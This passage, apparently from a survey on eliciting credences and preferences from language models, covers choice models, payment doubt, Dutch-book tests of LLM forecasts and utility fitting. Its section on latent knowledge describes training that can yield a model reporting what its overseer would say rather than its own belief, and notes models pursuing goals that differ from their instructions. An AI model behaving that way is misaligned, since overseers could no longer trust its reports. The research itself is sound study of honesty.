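Choices alone may not even reveal that a chooser has an ambiguity attitude. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models a chooser whose probability of taking option *i* is proportional to exp(*α* · *EU*ᵢ), where *EU*ᵢ is the option's expected utility given the chooser's own beliefs and values. When *α* = 0, all options are equally likely, and when *α* is large, the chooser almost always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

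Helzner fitted this model to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made among insurance claims and among urns, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's estimated *α* for the urns fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude showed no clear trend, but its results were too imprecise to rule one out.

The data constrained the estimates of beliefs and utilities much less than the estimate of *α*, because a low credence and an aversion to risk can lead to the same choice. In Helzner's simulations, choices with known odds narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1 percent, although they should in principle separate the two. An ambiguity-averse model can look like one with pessimistic beliefs and a high *α*, or like a noisy one. The tasks and models were limited and old, but the difficulty is mathematical, so it applies to newer models too.

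### Whether the payment comes, and to whom

Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive subjects, partly so that people will believe the promised payments. A model has good reason to doubt a promise of $8. Zhou and Ackerman's models may have ignored the sponsor because they didn't care about the outcome, or because they didn't believe there was a sponsor.

A model's doubt that it will receive a promised prize distorts its choice only when it doubts one option more than the other. If it thinks any promised prize has only a one-in-ten chance of materializing, all its chances shrink by the same factor and the best choice stays the same. But suppose its credence in an event is 0.6, and it fully trusts the lottery but is only 90 percent confident that somebody will check the event. It should then switch to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning passes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, rather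 than 0.6. The researcher can reduce the risk of unequal doubt by having the same computer settle both options, and can ask the model in a separate context how likely each payment is.

Most people pass a comprehension test on these methods but sometimes still misreport their beliefs. When a model answers correctly under one description of a method, that is weak evidence that it understands the method, as Claude Sonnet 5's bids in the reworded auction showed. A single row of a price list is the hardest format to misunderstand.

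A student who reports a belief on Tuesday is the same person who collects the money on Friday, but a model's conversation may end before the event resolves, and a later conversation with the same model won't remember the report. The designer can avoid the question of who gets paid by offering a consequence in the world, such as a donation. The model then has to care about the donation, but its conversation doesn't have to last until the donation is made. If the incentive is applied through training, the reward itself changes the model.

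### Betting against a model's forecasts

Checking a model's stated probabilities for a Dutch book requires none of the assumptions in the table, because the model never bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a bettor can build one against a set of stated probabilities exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all.

Andrews and Sarkar treat a model's forecasts of stock returns as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the return falls in a given range. In the case described earlier, tickets on two neighboring ranges cost 40.00 and 38.33 cents, while a ticket on the combined range sells for 81.67 cents. A bettor who buys the first two and sells the third keeps 3.3 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, because the payouts always cancel.

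In general, the guaranteed profit is

max*ᵦ* min*ⱼ* Σ*ᵢ* *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*), with Σ*ᵢ* |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

Here *pᵢ* is the stated probability of event *i*, *bᵢ* is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if the event occurs in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome. A worst-case profit of 0.05 means that at least one probability must change by five percentage points before the whole set is consistent.

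Across 15 models and 14 events per stock, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so random variation doesn't explain its inconsistencies. Asking about each event separately seems to matter more, since the profit fell almost to zero when the model saw all 14 events at once. The profit could rise about tenfold when the person asking mentioned having had coffee, having savings in the company, or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. A prize or payoff table also adds text to the prompt, so researchers should check that it doesn't have the same effect.

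The test works even for events that nobody can check yet. Forecasts of a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead allowed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents. But consistency is not enough to show that a report expresses a belief. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of an absurd outcome is consistent, and that a model's answers may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. The near-zero profit on the full list may show only that the model can make numbers add up. A large profit is more informative, because it means that no single set of credences could have produced the reports as stated.

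### What rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee

Training with a score seems to avoid the doubts about imaginary prizes, because the score actually changes the model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what such training can achieve. Latent knowledge here means what a system knows about facts its developers can't observe.

Their example is a model that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer checks its answers during training, using code simple enough that the engineer is always right. A model that reports what it believes about the code would earn full marks, and so would one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers would differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, and no such code appeared in training.

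If the training procedure cannot favor one of these models over the other, it may produce the second. Training based only on behavior therefore cannot guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, because then every model that performs optimally under the feedback predicts the engineer.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one that scoring rules solve. A scoring rule takes the subject's goals as given and makes honesty the best way to achieve them in the situation at hand. Friedl and colleagues instead ask how to shape the model's goals so that it stays honest later, when nobody scores it. They also study flat assertions, such as "the code is correct", rather than probabilities.

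This difficulty still arises when developers train a model with a scoring rule. Suppose they score its medical probabilities against the diagnoses that doctors record. The model's credence that a patient has a rare disease is 0.8, but its credence that a doctor will record the disease is only 0.3. The quadratic rule, working as designed, then rewards a report of 0.3, which is the model's belief about the record rather than about the disease.

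The theorem implies that a good score on checkable events doesn't prove a model is honest about the rest. It doesn't establish how likely the dishonest model is, or rule out getting an honest one through training that also uses the model's internal activations or favors honest models for some other reason.

### Are consistent responses enough?

A skeptic can argue that the methods measure nothing in a subject without real preferences over the payoffs. The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that the subject wants to win. If a model only writes what a person who wants to win might write, the proof doesn't apply to its reports. Zhou and Ackerman's writers, who ranked outcomes neatly and then ignored them, fit this view.

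Economists don't observe wanting in people either. They observe choices and summarize them with a utility function. By that standard, some models do fairly well. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, the penalties inferred from the models' decisions predicted how much the prompts would reduce losses, with a correlation of 0.91. Predictions that assumed the models had fully adopted the stated penalties had a correlation of only 0.56. The comparison favors the inferred penalties because they came from the same decisions, but it suggests that the models were pursuing something orderly that differed from their instructions.

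Training can bring the two closer together. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward chosen levels of risk aversion, and it then scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated identical options alike. Many untrained models failed that test. A researcher could use the same kind of training to make a model prefer winning a neutral prize, then check that the training had not changed the model's plain probabilities.

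Researchers can infer a credence from a model's choices, whether or not the model feels anything about the prize, if they measure the consistency of its responses instead of assuming it. They need to confirm that the model recovers known chances, that its switch point doesn't depend on the size of the prize, and that it has no reason to care about the event itself.

The skeptic's argument is stronger when a model has a reason to misreport. A student who wants to look confident may still report honestly if exaggerating costs her money. A model that responds to prizes only when asked to choose between them has no such incentive to report honestly, and a scoring rule in the prompt would not create one.
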